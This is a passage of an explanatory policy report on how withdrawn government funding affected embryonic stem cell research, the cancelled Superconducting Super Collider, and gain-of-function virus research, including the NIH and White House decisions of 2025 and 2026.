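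The same calculation with other stem cell research as the comparison gives an expected share of just over 35 percent, and almost no shortfall. Both sets of data therefore show a loss compared with RNAi, but little or none compared with other stem cell research. The choice of comparison affects the result more than the method of counting does. RNAi is the better match for a new and exciting field, but other stem cell research better reflects American strength in this branch of biology. Patents complicate both comparisons because Wisconsin had patented the discovery only in the United States, which may have made the work more expensive for Americans whatever the government did.

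Even the larger estimates imply a short delay. The number of papers grew from 42 in the first five years to about 1,800 in the next seven, so output was doubling every year or two. At that rate, the 25 percent gap that Furman and colleagues found in 2007 amounts to a delay of five to ten months. The worldwide delay was shorter because Americans wrote only about a third of the papers and some foreign scientists did more work because of the policy. Researchers in China, India and Brazil told one interviewer that American reluctance gave them a real chance to make a difference in the field.

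### Derivation moved abroad

The policy had a clearer effect on derivation. Federal money could not fund derivation or, after August 2001, research on the new lines. Moon and Cho (2014), whose results Vakili and colleagues summarise, separated papers on derivation from other research on the cells and found that American scientists' performance in derivation fell by about 6 percent relative to their performance in the field overall. By contrast, scientists in the flexible countries had a share of derivation research between 2002 and 2005 that was 17.8 percent higher than their share of the field as a whole.

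Derivation accounts for fewer than a tenth of papers on the cells, so a decline in derivation hardly affects the totals. But everyone else's experiments depend on the lines it produces. By 2005, according to figures that Furman and colleagues reprint, scientists in the United States had published 46 lines and those in South Korea 29.

Americans also took part in the work abroad. Moon and Cho found that collaboration with the flexible countries was especially common in derivation. Vakili and colleagues found that, across the whole field, Americans had co-authors in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times in other stem cell research and RNAi. Similarly, Furman and colleagues found that papers with only American authors averaged 47 percent below expectation after 2001, while papers Americans wrote with foreigners did not fall.

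Research could move abroad this way without scientists having to emigrate. A scientist in Boston could design an experiment and analyse the results while a partner in Israel or Britain handled the cells that were ineligible for federal funding. In 2004, more than 200 members of the House wrote to Bush that some scientists had also moved abroad, and that it was becoming harder to attract new ones to the field.

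### California and the other states

States provided the largest known replacement for federal funding. In November 2004 California's voters approved Proposition 71, which committed $3 billion over ten years to stem cell research. Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey were also funding human embryonic stem cell research by 2006, and Maryland and New York joined in 2007 and 2008. The states acted partly because they feared losing scientists and biotechnology companies to other places.

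States provided $250 million for the research in 2007, nearly three times what NIH spent in the following fiscal year. If the $35 million rise in NIH's regular spending after 2008 is roughly what Bush's policy had been withholding each year, the states provided about seven times the amount withheld (*r* was near 7, in the notation used earlier). In 2002, state money had replaced almost nothing. The true figure for 2007 is uncertain, because NIH might have spent much more if there had been no cut-off date and scientists had spent the intervening years applying for grants.

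States that funded embryonic stem cell research published more papers on it, but only after a delay. Vakili and colleagues found that output grew at a similar pace in all the states until about 2007. It then rose sharply in the states that had started funding early and fell in those that never did. States that started later fell behind at first and then recovered. California ended up with 30 percent of American papers on the cells and Massachusetts with 12 percent. Both states were already strong in biology, which is partly why they chose to fund the research, but that does not easily explain why output diverged only after the funding began.

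State money cannot explain the whole recovery, because the leading universities had nearly caught up by 2004, before most of the state programmes began. Private donations and foreign partners probably helped them first, and the states then paid for a larger expansion. Institutions without wealthy donors waited longer, and those in states that offered no funding may never have caught up.

Replacement funding can also outlast the withdrawal that prompted it. California's agency is now a $12 billion funder of stem cell and gene therapy research (Jensen, 2026, *New Era at the $12 Billion California Stem Cell Agency*), and in September 2026 it was still choosing clinical trials to support. Company funding has been less steady. In January 2009, Geron received permission for the first trial of human embryonic stem cells in patients, as a treatment for spinal cord injuries. It ended its stem cell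 work in November 2011 to save money, after treating four people with no sign of benefit.

### A way around the embryo

Scientists also looked for ways to obtain stem cells without using embryos. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's group at Kyoto University added four genes to mouse skin cells and made some of them behave like embryonic stem cells. In 2007 Yamanaka's group and one at the University of Wisconsin did the same with human skin cells. These *induced pluripotent stem cells* can develop into many kinds of tissue, and Yamanaka shared a Nobel Prize for them in 2012.

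The Bush policy was intended partly to encourage such alternatives, as The New Atlantis points out, and its supporters could reasonably see the discovery as a success. But there is little evidence that the policy caused it. The first result came from Japan, and Yamanaka had found the genes by studying mouse embryos, which American policy did not restrict. Researchers also had a medical reason to make cells that match a patient, since the patient's immune system might accept them.

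### The decisions of January 2026

NIH has recently begun to withdraw from this area again, announcing on 22 January 2026 that it would immediately stop supporting research that uses human fetal tissue from elective abortions (NIH, 2026). It had funded 77 such projects in fiscal year 2024, and the number had been falling since 2019. NIH argued that newer methods, such as miniature organs grown from cells, could replace the tissue. *Nature* replied in an editorial that these organs do not yet accurately reproduce the biology of fetal cells.

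A House committee had included the same restriction in its bill for 2026, as a rider against funding research on fetal tissue from induced abortions, but the final act left it out, according to the Congressional Research Service. Because the existing restriction is an agency policy, a later administration can reverse it without Congress. Clinton ordered an end to an earlier moratorium on fetal tissue research within days of taking office in 1993.

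The day after the fetal tissue decision, NIH stopped reviewing new embryonic stem cell lines and asked the public where other methods could replace the cells. Its notice (NIH, 2026) says researchers may continue to use the 503 lines already approved. It adds that NIH's support for the cells had levelled off since 2019, while its support for induced pluripotent stem cells was growing. NIH had last approved a new line in December 2023.

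Comments closed on 24 April. The Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, applauded the review in its *Public Comment* (2026). FASEB asked NIH to lift the pause, as Randolph (2026) reported in *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility*. ISSCR, an international society of nearly 5,000 stem cell scientists and others, also asked for this. It said researchers still need embryonic cells as the standard for checking induced ones, and that treatments for Parkinson's disease and type 1 diabetes had reached the last stage of clinical trials.

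The pause should do the field little harm at first. American scientists have 503 lines to work with, compared with the 21 they had under Bush, and no new line had been approved for two years. Ending support for the existing lines would be a far larger step. ISSCR also questioned the moral purpose of further limits. The rider already keeps federal money out of derivation, so the society argued that new restrictions "would not prevent a single human embryo from being destroyed", as quoted in the Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*. Supporters of Bush's cut-off date had answered this argument in 2001 by saying that government funding for research on new lines gives others a reason to make them.

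## The cancelled Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) was a giant particle accelerator that the US government started building near Waxahachie, Texas, and abandoned in October 1993. By then the government and the state of Texas had spent about $2 billion on it. Stem cell scientists who could not use federal money turned to donors, companies and state governments, but nobody offered to finish the collider. American physicists who wanted to continue this kind of research had to use a smaller machine in Europe.

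### A machine with nothing to sell

A collider accelerates tiny particles to nearly the speed of light and makes them hit each other. Some of the collision's energy turns into new particles. Heavier particles take more energy to make, so physicists looking for them need more powerful machines. The SSC was to send two beams of protons in opposite directions around an 87-kilometre ring and collide them at 40 trillion electron volts (TeV). Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb point out in their history of the project that this was nearly three times the design energy of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, later built the LHC in a 27-kilometre tunnel.

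Physicists mainly wanted to find the Higgs boson, a particle that would help explain why other particles have mass, but they did not know how heavy it was. A proton's energy is divided among the smaller particles inside it, so only about a tenth of the energy of a proton collision can go into making something new. Riordan (2016) explains that the designers chose 40 TeV so that the machine would find the Higgs, or whatever else did its job, even if it was very heavy. The Higgs turned out to be light, at about an eighth of a TeV, and the LHC found it with collisions of 7 to 8 TeV.

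The Superconducting Super Collider was built to look for particles such as the Higgs boson, which no company could sell. The Cato Institute, a think tank that usually opposes government spending, reported the official argument that only government would pay for such "pure" research, and put the cost of running the machine at $350 million a year. GAO's *Federal Research* (1993) predicted no direct benefit to national security, so the military had little to gain either. Texas did promise $900 million, because it wanted the high-technology jobs.

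### From $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion

President Reagan approved the collider in January 1987. The official estimates then rose as follows:

| Date | Estimated cost | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| January 1987 | $4.4 billion | first estimate, without detectors |
| 1989 | $5.9 billion | inflation |
| Early 1991 | $8.25 billion | technical changes and a review of labour costs |
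| June 1993 | over $11 billion | slower funding and costs left out earlier |

The Energy Department, which ran the project, had some warning. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that an internal cost estimate had already reached $11.8 billion in the autumn of 1990.

The magnets were one cause of the rising cost. The collider needed about 10,000 of them to steer and focus its beams, and better calculations showed that the original design would lose too many protons. According to Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was*, redesigning the magnets added about $2 billion. Wolfgang Panofsky, the founding director of the Stanford accelerator laboratory, wanted to save money by lowering the energy to 35 TeV, but an advisory panel unanimously rejected this in 1990. Riordan thinks politics influenced the decision as well as physics, because a weaker SSC would have looked more like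 the machine CERN was planning, and Congress might have asked why Americans did not join that one.

Limiting each year's funding raised the collider's total cost further. In June 1993 GAO told Congress that the limits would lengthen construction and add $1.6 to $2.4 billion. A project that takes longer has to pay its staff and overheads for more years.

The government had counted on $2.6 billion from Texas and foreign countries. After Texas's promised share, $1.7 billion still had to come from abroad, and the only foreign pledge was $50 million from India. The Reagan administration had presented the SSC as a way to restore American leadership in physics, which gave other governments little reason to pay for it. Europe also had its own plans at CERN, which left Japan as the remaining prospect. In early 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, circulated a draft letter in which President Clinton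 would ask the Japanese prime minister for a billion dollars. Clinton's advisers objected that the request might seem to give the collider priority over Japanese aid to Russia, and Clinton never sent the letter.

Many American physicists in other fields also opposed the collider because they expected it to take money from their own research. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate who studied solids and liquids, complained of the "almost complete irrelevance" of particle physics to real life and to the rest of science. Anderson and others made their case in newspapers and at congressional hearings, so members of Congress who wanted to stop the project could quote eminent scientists.

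### The votes of 1993

The House of Representatives had voted 331 to 92 in 1989 to go ahead with construction. It voted to stop the project in 1992, but the Senate rescued it. In June 1993 the House again voted against the collider, by 280 to 150, and on 30 September the Senate again voted to keep it, by 57 to 42, as AIP's *Back from the Precipice* (1993) reported at the time. (AIP is the American Institute of Physics.)

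A committee from both houses then had to agree on a single bill. The collider's supporters kept its main House critics off the committee, which funded the project in full. On 19 October the House voted 282 to 143 to send the bill back with instructions to end the project. The committee complied on 21 October, and Clinton signed the bill on 28 October.

Accounts of the House vote differ on its date and count. APS's *October 1993*, a history column from the American Physical Society, gives 27 October and 283 to 143. The roll-call record in Voteview's *103rd Congress > House > Vote 495* (1993) gives 19 October and 282 to 143, as does AIP's *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993), published nine days after the vote. Congress still had to approve the final bill in the last week of October, which may explain the later date.

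Congress cancelled the collider because of its cost. Sherwood Boehlert, who helped lead the opposition in the House, called the project "good science" but not "affordable science". According to *A senate victory would turn the tide after house defeat*, the journal *Science* polled the House members who had changed sides between 1992 and 1993. Most described their vote as an attack on the deficit and said they still approved of the collider, so they were not trying to slow particle physics.

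Cost was only part of the reason the collider was cancelled. The International Space Station had many of the same problems and survived, partly because it supported far more jobs in more parts of the country, as AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) pointed out. Clinton (1993), in *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1994*, complained that the act ending the collider also contained over $300 million more for water projects than he had requested. Raddick reported on a panel of people involved in the project, including Thomas Kirk, a former deputy director of the SSC laboratory. Kirk did not think the price had killed the collider, because other large physics projects had doubled in cost and still been finished. He also complained that the project's three leaders in Texas rarely spoke to one another. Congress was looking for savings, and the SSC's reputation for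 bad management made it an easier target.

### How late the Higgs discovery was

CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in July 2012. Roy Schwitters, who had directed the SSC laboratory, told The Texas Tribune (2012) that the SSC could have found it a decade earlier. The Dallas Observer's *How Texas Came Within an Atom’s Breadth of Discovering the God Particle* gives the figure as 15 years.

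Cancelling the SSC cannot have delayed the discovery of the Higgs boson by 15 years, because the machine would not have been finished by 1997. In 1992 the government planned to complete it in 1999, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1992). The Clinton administration then proposed extending construction by three years, to about 2002.

The next step is to estimate how long the SSC would have taken to find the Higgs once it was running. The number of Higgs bosons a collider produces each second is

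*R* = *L* × *σ*,

where *L*, the luminosity, measures how intensely the beams meet and *σ* measures how likely a collision is to make a Higgs. The SSC's design had a tenth of the LHC's luminosity. John Gunion, a physicist at the University of California, Davis, estimated that it would still have produced about half as many Higgs bosons, because its higher energy made each one easier to produce. For both figures to be right, *σ* must have been about five times as large at the SSC. The LHC took about three years to find the Higgs after it began operating in 2009. At half the rate, the SSC might have needed six.

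| Assumption | SSC starts | Higgs found | Years before 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original schedule, three years of running | 1999 | 2002 | 10 |
| Stretched schedule, three years of running | 2002 | 2005 | 7 |
| Stretched schedule, six years of running | 2002 | 2008 | 4 |

Schwitters's figure therefore depends on a schedule that the government was already abandoning before the cancellation. A delay of four to seven years is more likely, and further construction problems at the Super Collider would have shortened it. The LHC had a serious accident with its magnets in 2008.

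The United States might also have found the Higgs sooner with a less ambitious machine. Riordan thinks that a 20 TeV collider, or a billion-dollar extension of Fermilab, the existing laboratory near Chicago, would probably have survived the budget cuts and found the Higgs long before 2012. An article in Physics World suggests starting with a simpler collider for electrons and their antiparticles in the same tunnel, which might have found the Higgs before 2000 while engineers were still developing the magnets for protons. Some of the lost time is therefore due to what physicists chose to build in the 1980s.

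Physicists also hoped to find more than the Higgs. No collider has reached the 40 TeV planned for the SSC. Under CERN's plans, a proton collider of about 85 TeV would start in 2073, about seventy years after the SSC might have opened. By this measure, the cancellation caused by far the longest delay of any funding withdrawal described so far, though nobody knows whether there is anything to discover at those energies.

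### Staff, students and laboratory budgets

When the project ended, it employed about 2,000 people in Texas, about 200 of them scientists. A 1994 survey by *Science* found that about half the scientists, or roughly 100 people, had left physics, some for the financial industry. AIP's *It's Over* (1993) projected that the decision would affect 15,000 jobs across the country, but most of these were jobs the project would have created later.

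The American Physical Society's division for the physics of beams, which covers accelerators, shrank from 3.4 percent of the society's members in 1993 to 2.3 percent in 2013, and lost 361 people. The cancellation probably contributed, but American physics also changed in many other ways over those twenty years.

The evidence about students is mostly anecdotal. In *Supercollider's Cancellation Changes Physicists' Lives*, Hsu interviewed physicists in the Boston area four months after the vote. Harvard had lost about half a million dollars and laid off two engineers, but most of its professors had other projects to work on. Few graduate students had worked on the SSC, because it was so far from producing data. They worried more about finding jobs, and many recent graduates had gone to Wall Street. At Tufts University, a team had been two and a half weeks from mass-producing parts for a detector.

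Existing American laboratories kept working, but they did not receive the collider's budget. The following year a Senate committee added $10 million to the Energy Department's request for particle physics. According to AIP, the money was partly meant to bring operating budgets closer to their 1994 level, so the department had evidently proposed to cut them. The same committee approved $40 million for a new machine at Stanford. Both sums were small compared with the $640 million Congress had set aside for the SSC in 1994 alone.

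### Where the money and the people went

The physicists who had hoped to gain from the cancellation were disappointed. The cancellation saved nothing in its first year, because Congress assigned the whole $640 million to closing the project. GAO's *Federal Research* (1994) put the closing cost at $568 million, before any settlement of Texas's demand for the return of $539 million. AIP's *DOE FY 1994 Final Conference Report* shows that the bill that ended the SSC gave materials science only what the administration had requested. The bill gave a planned neutron source for studying materials $17 million of the $39 million requested. APS concludes that other areas of physics received no increase from the cancellation and that the LHC benefited most.

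*Risks and Benefits of Building the SSC* (1988), a study for Congress, had listed joining CERN as an option before construction began. After the SSC was cancelled, the LHC was the only candidate for a new high-energy proton collider, and CERN's member states approved it 14 months later. The United States eventually contributed about half a billion dollars, according to *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth* (Canelli, 2026). Japan, which had never paid for the SSC, also contributed, as did Canada, China, India and Russia.

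The American share was about 5 percent of the LHC's full cost of nearly $10 billion, including labour, and about an eighteenth of the roughly $9 billion that the United States would still have had to find for the SSC. In return, American physicists got a role in the discovery of the Higgs, but on a machine that other countries controlled and that had about a third of the SSC's planned energy. Anthony Mann, who had worked full-time on the Tufts detector, planned to study neutrinos rather than join the LHC because he did not want to travel constantly to Europe.

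Engineers had been designing the LHC since the 1980s, so CERN had not been waiting for American money to start. But CERN's budget was tight, and Canelli says it cut about 800 permanent staff to pay for construction. The world therefore got one large proton collider when it might have had two, although Europe might not have gone ahead with the LHC if a much more powerful machine had been nearing completion in Texas.

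### Why one machine is easy to stop

The formula used earlier for delay assumes that a field with less money does less research. If a government cuts a field of small grants by half, perhaps half the projects continue, but a collider with half a ring can't do any of its research. When Congress stopped the SSC, the project had spent $2 billion, finished about a fifth of the collider and dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel, but had produced no collisions.

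A large machine also needs its funding approved many times. If construction takes ten years and the project has an independent 90 percent chance of getting through each year's budget, its chance of being finished is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. Refusing a tenth of small grants each year would do much less damage, because the rest would still produce results. The real odds for a large machine are better than 35 percent, since a project's supporters in one year usually support it the next. But each delay raises the cost and gives opponents a better argument, as the SSC's supporters found after Congress trimmed its budget in 1992.

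CERN protected the LHC from some of this. A council of member states oversees the laboratory and usually decides by consensus, so the project did not face a separate annual vote in a national parliament. The LHC survived a cost increase from 2.8 billion to 4.3 billion Swiss francs. CERN also had an existing tunnel and an experienced staff, while the SSC had to create a new laboratory in Texas, which Riordan and his co-authors estimate added $2 billion to its cost.

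A single machine is most vulnerable when one government pays for nearly all of it and can reconsider the funding every year. Even then, cancelling the machine does not stop the whole field. Particle physics continued at Fermilab and Stanford, and theorists could keep writing papers without a collider. Large AI data centres are also expensive, but companies own most of them and can sell their output.

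### Who would pay for the next collider

CERN now wants to build the Future Circular Collider (FCC) in a tunnel about 91 kilometres long. The first machine, which would start in the late 2040s, would collide electrons with their antiparticles to study the Higgs in detail. The 85 TeV proton collider would come later. In May 2026 the CERN Council chose the first machine as its preferred next project and asked the laboratory's managers to work out how to pay for it, with a decision due by 2028 (CERN, 2026).

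The Future Circular Collider would cost about $18 billion, and CERN's 24 member states would probably have to pay at least two-thirds of that, according to *CERN accepts $1bn in private cash towards Future Circular Collider* (Banks, 2026). Germany, the largest contributor, has doubted that the project is affordable. *Nachfolger des LHC* (WinFuture, 2026) reported that in October 2026 CERN's director-general was still trying to persuade European governments to support it despite their rising defence costs and ageing populations. China's rival collider is no more certain, since the government left it out of the five-year plan that began in 2026.

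In December 2025, CERN announced that private donors had pledged €860 million, or about $1 billion. It was the first time individuals and foundations had offered to help build one of CERN's flagship machines. The donors include the Breakthrough Prize Foundation, a fund belonging to the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, and the entrepreneurs John Elkann and Xavier Niel.

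The pledge is more than anyone outside government offered the SSC, but it is only about 6 percent of the FCC's price. If the member states covered two-thirds of the price, the donors would provide a sixth of the remaining $6 billion. If the states refused their $12 billion, the donation would replace at most a twelfth of it (*r* of about 0.08), which would not build any part of the machine that physicists could use. The donors have offered to add to public funding for the collider, which the member states have yet to approve.

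## The funding pauses on gain-of-function virus research

The US government has also withheld money from virus research because officials feared that some experiments could start a pandemic, whereas Congress cancelled the Super Collider to save money and opponents of embryo research objected on moral grounds. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and the disputed experiments could make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. The government paused funding for these experiments from 2014 to 2017 and suspended it again in 2025. In July 2026 it adopted a policy of not funding the most dangerous work at all.

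### The pause of October 2014

In 2011, laboratories in Wisconsin and the Netherlands caused an outcry by revealing that they were trying to alter a deadly bird flu so that it could pass between mammals. Accidents at government laboratories made the dispute more urgent in 2014. McNeil (2017), in *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted*, recalls that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention exposed its workers to anthrax and sent a deadly flu virus to a laboratory that had asked for a harmless one. The same year, NIH found vials of smallpox that had been forgotten in a freezer for 50 years.

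On 17 October the U.S. Government (2014) announced that it would release no new money for certain experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe lung diseases. The pause applied if officials could reasonably expect an experiment to make one of these viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. Scientists could still track natural outbreaks, run computer models and study single genes.

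A month after the pause began, the U.S. Government (2014) explained in answers to common questions that it had halted work under contract but had only asked scientists with existing grants, and those with no government money, to stop voluntarily. Grant holders who ignored the request could keep working only until their current instalment ran out, because the pause also covered continuation funding.

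NIH first wrote to the leaders of 18 projects that might fall under the pause. Francis Collins, the NIH director at the time, put the final count at 21.

### Ten exemptions and a three-year wait

The head of a funding agency could exempt a project by finding in writing that it was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Of the 21 projects the pause first stopped, NIH eventually funded 10 through this exemption, five on flu and five on MERS. The other 11 remained stopped for the full length of the pause.

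The government had planned to finish within a year, allowing six months for advice and three for writing a new policy. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, would draft recommendations, and scientists would discuss them at National Academies meetings. The process took 38 months. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, but NIH lifted the pause only on 19 December, when the health department adopted its own review framework (NIH, *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017).

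The pause affected at least one foreign laboratory, because the United States helped fund this kind of research abroad. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, had won approval for bird flu studies before the pause and then had to wait. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reported that he hoped to resubmit the studies when the pause ended. A foreign scientist with enough European funding would not have had to wait.

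Collins's figures count projects, so they give little information about how many papers the pause prevented, or whether anyone changed career or moved abroad. These effects would be harder to measure than they were for stem cells. If each of the 11 projects would have produced three papers a year, the pause prevented or delayed about 105 papers. Scientists publish thousands of papers on influenza and coronaviruses, so ordinary yearly variation could easily hide a loss of that size. A better study would follow the 21 research groups and compare the exempted ones with the rest, although the comparison would be imperfect because officials exempted the projects they considered most urgent.

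### A review panel with few cases

The framework that replaced the pause covered any pathogen likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. If a project was expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced version of such a pathogen, a panel of health department officials had to review it before NIH could fund it. Applicants had to show that the science was sound and that no equally effective, safer method existed. The risks also had to be "justified" by the benefits. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, wanted a rule requiring the benefits to outweigh the risks.

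Collins did not consider the framework a significant change, since NIH had been approving some of these experiments case by case throughout the pause. By 2021 the panel had reviewed only three projects. The pause had stopped 21, though the two numbers are not strictly comparable because the definitions differed. The panel saw only the proposals NIH sent it, and NIH staff decided which ones met the definition, so an agency that wanted to fund a project also judged whether the project needed outside review.

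In February 2022 the government asked the advisory board to evaluate the framework (NSABB, 2023). By then the COVID-19 pandemic had made the subject far more political. Some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory, and the United States had funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the outbreak began. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), these concerns led to a new policy in May 2024 that would send more experiments to special review, though it was narrower than an earlier proposal.

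Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist and longtime critic of the government's rules, gave the new policy an A minus. He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky research. Universities spent the next year preparing for the policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* reports that on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

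### The 2025 suspensions

The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) required agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China and in other countries without adequate oversight, and to suspend federally funded work of this kind everywhere else until a new policy was ready. The order covered any infectious agent or toxin, whereas the 2014 pause covered only three kinds of virus.

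To carry out the order, NIH asked the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of NIH that pays for most research on infections, to list every existing grant that might qualify. Staff there made a list and then removed projects they judged safe. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a statement in which NIH said that the staff had acted inappropriately and that its deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had ordered them to submit the full list for a pause.

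By July 2025, NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 that concerned tuberculosis, and reported that Memoli had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. The American Society for Microbiology and other organisations wrote to NIH's director that the suspensions were delaying treatments and diagnostic tests (ASM, 2025).

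Which projects are suspended depends heavily on how reviewers read the order's definition. For example, the order covered experiments that could make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, if the results could cause "significant societal consequences". A tuberculosis researcher may need to understand drug resistance to design a better drug. A reviewer who considers only whether the work could create resistance will stop it, while one who also considers how likely a disaster is may let it continue. NIH staff had apparently tried to assess that likelihood before Memoli overruled them.

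### The policy of July 2026

The order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, until early September 2025. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

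The policy divides risky experiments into two groups. Federal agencies may not fund "dangerous" gain-of-function research, which could seriously damage society and either seeks certain harmful changes in a biological agent or has a substantial risk of producing them. Recreating an extinct pathogen falls in this group. Agencies may fund "potential" gain-of-function research, where such a change is merely possible, but only after a new independent body confirms that it is not "dangerous". That body may also check up to a quarter of the projects that scientists declared harmless. Purely computational work remains eligible unless it involves a foreign institution or person the government distrusts. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that a group of officials will monitor the use of AI in biology instead.

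Scientists may find it hard to tell in advance which group an experiment belongs to. The policy's opening pages describe research whose risks exceed its benefits and that nobody should do "in any circumstance", although officials should, according to a footnote, weigh the possible medical benefits. The policy also requires a risk plan for every potential gain-of-function project an agency is considering, but defines the plan as "not a plan on how to allow" such work. Lipsitch, by then at Stanford and still in favour of stricter controls, said in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that the policy could prove too permissive, too restrictive or somewhere in between.

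The new policy did not release the suspended projects. NIH told scientists in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the projects would stay on hold until agencies had issued detailed guidance, due in mid-November 2026, and set up the review body. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese version of Reardon's report, 40 projects were affected, about half of them on tuberculosis. Some of the others studied antibodies and were not directly connected with altering a pathogen. Even if the agencies met their deadline, many of these scientists would have waited about 16 months without any finding that their own experiments were dangerous.

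### Research that someone else pays for

All of these measures control only what the government will pay for. In October 2022 Boston University and NIH disagreed publicly over whether that control covered an experiment with a modified version of the virus that causes COVID-19, which researchers at the university had reported. NIH officials said the university should have told them about the experiment beforehand because NIH had given the researchers grants. The university replied that it did not have to ask NIH, because it had paid for the experiment itself and NIH money had only helped to develop tools the researchers used. The university's own safety committee and the city's health agency had approved the work.

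The dispute was partly about whether the experiment was dangerous at all, since the university said the modified virus was less deadly to mice than the original. But if the university was right that it had paid for the experiment itself, the 2017 framework would not have applied whatever the risk, because it governed only officials' decisions about whether to fund proposals. Ebright and Lipsitch had both warned about this gap when the framework appeared. Ebright wanted the rules to cover all such research, and Lipsitch wanted the funding moratorium extended to privately funded experiments.

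The 2026 policy narrows the gap by attaching conditions to the institution as well as to the project:

| Who pays for the experiment, and where | What the 2026 policy does |
|---|---|
| Federal government, in any laboratory | Refuses money for dangerous work and sends borderline work to review |
| Someone else, at an institution with federal life-science funding | Requires the institution to look for such work and report it every year, and urges it to stop dangerous work |
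| Someone else, at an American institution without that funding | Urges similar oversight, and warns that refusal may affect future funding |
| Someone else, in a foreign laboratory | Encourages the world to stop such work |

Under these rules, Boston University would have had to check its own experiment against the definitions and report it to its main federal funder if it qualified. But the reports are yearly, so one can arrive after the experiment has ended. The rules also do not clearly forbid the university from running the experiment with its own money, even if the work is dangerous.

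Conditions on an institution can still be strong. Any recipient that breaks the policy's oversight and reporting rules may lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for life-science funding for up to five years. Grants must also include a statement that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. This refers to the False Claims Act, under which the government can sue a recipient that lies to obtain federal money and recover three times the amount the government lost.

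NIH already uses the possible loss of funding to enforce laboratory safety. Institutions that accept its support must follow its guidelines on genetic engineering to keep their grants. In an August 2026 draft, NIH (2026) proposed extending such rules to other biological hazards, including natural microbes that cause human disease. NIH has no such leverage over companies that have never taken a federal grant.

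Some laws apply regardless of who funds the research. For example, American laboratories must register with the government before they handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. However, this requirement depends on a list, so it may not cover a risky experiment on an unlisted organism.

To address this problem, the 2025 order gave officials 180 days to develop a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous gain-of-function research conducted without federal funding, and to propose legislation if they lacked the authority. The 2026 policy, issued more than 14 months after the order, provides only for a working group to explore the options, including for privately funded research. According to a footnote in the policy, Congress would have to pass a new statute to stop all such work by Americans. That would be a ban rather than a withdrawal of funding.

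The US government has less control over research abroad. Ending American grants to a laboratory in China stops the experiments only if nobody else will pay for them. As with IVF, the government also loses the ability to attach safety conditions to its funding. Those conditions may have been weak in practice, and the White House argues that enforcement in China was too unreliable to justify the risk.

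### Fewer accidents or fewer treatments

The argument for the pauses starts with laboratory accidents, most of which, Lipsitch pointed out, come from human error that better buildings do not prevent. A worker can go home without knowing they are infected. Lipsitch also thought the experiments had contributed modest scientific knowledge and almost nothing to preparation for pandemics. If that is right, stopping them would sacrifice little and remove a small chance of an enormous disaster.

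Even a small chance of causing a pandemic could matter. Suppose that each of the 11 projects stopped from 2014 to 2017 would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing one. Over 38 months, the pause prevented about 35 project-years of work, and so removed about a 1 in 290 chance of a pandemic. If the pandemic would have killed 10 million people, the pause saved about 35,000 lives on average. With a risk ten times smaller, it saved 3,500. The risks and death toll here are invented, and scientists disagree about the real values by large factors. Experience can't settle the question, because even at the higher risk, the world would very probably have escaped such a pandemic without any pause.

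The calculation assumes that nobody did the experiments elsewhere. If half the work had moved to equally safe laboratories with other funding, the benefit would have been half as large. If that half had moved to laboratories where accidents were more than twice as common, the pause would have increased the overall risk of an accident.

Defenders of the research expect more from it than Lipsitch does. Flu viruses change constantly, and an experiment may show which changes would be dangerous before they appear in nature. Samuel Stanley, who chaired the advisory board in 2017, called nature "the ultimate bioterrorist" and said scientists had to stay a step ahead. The American government accepted part of this argument even during the first pause, when it exempted 10 projects as urgently necessary. Those exemptions suggest that officials could protect some of the most useful work without funding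 all of it.

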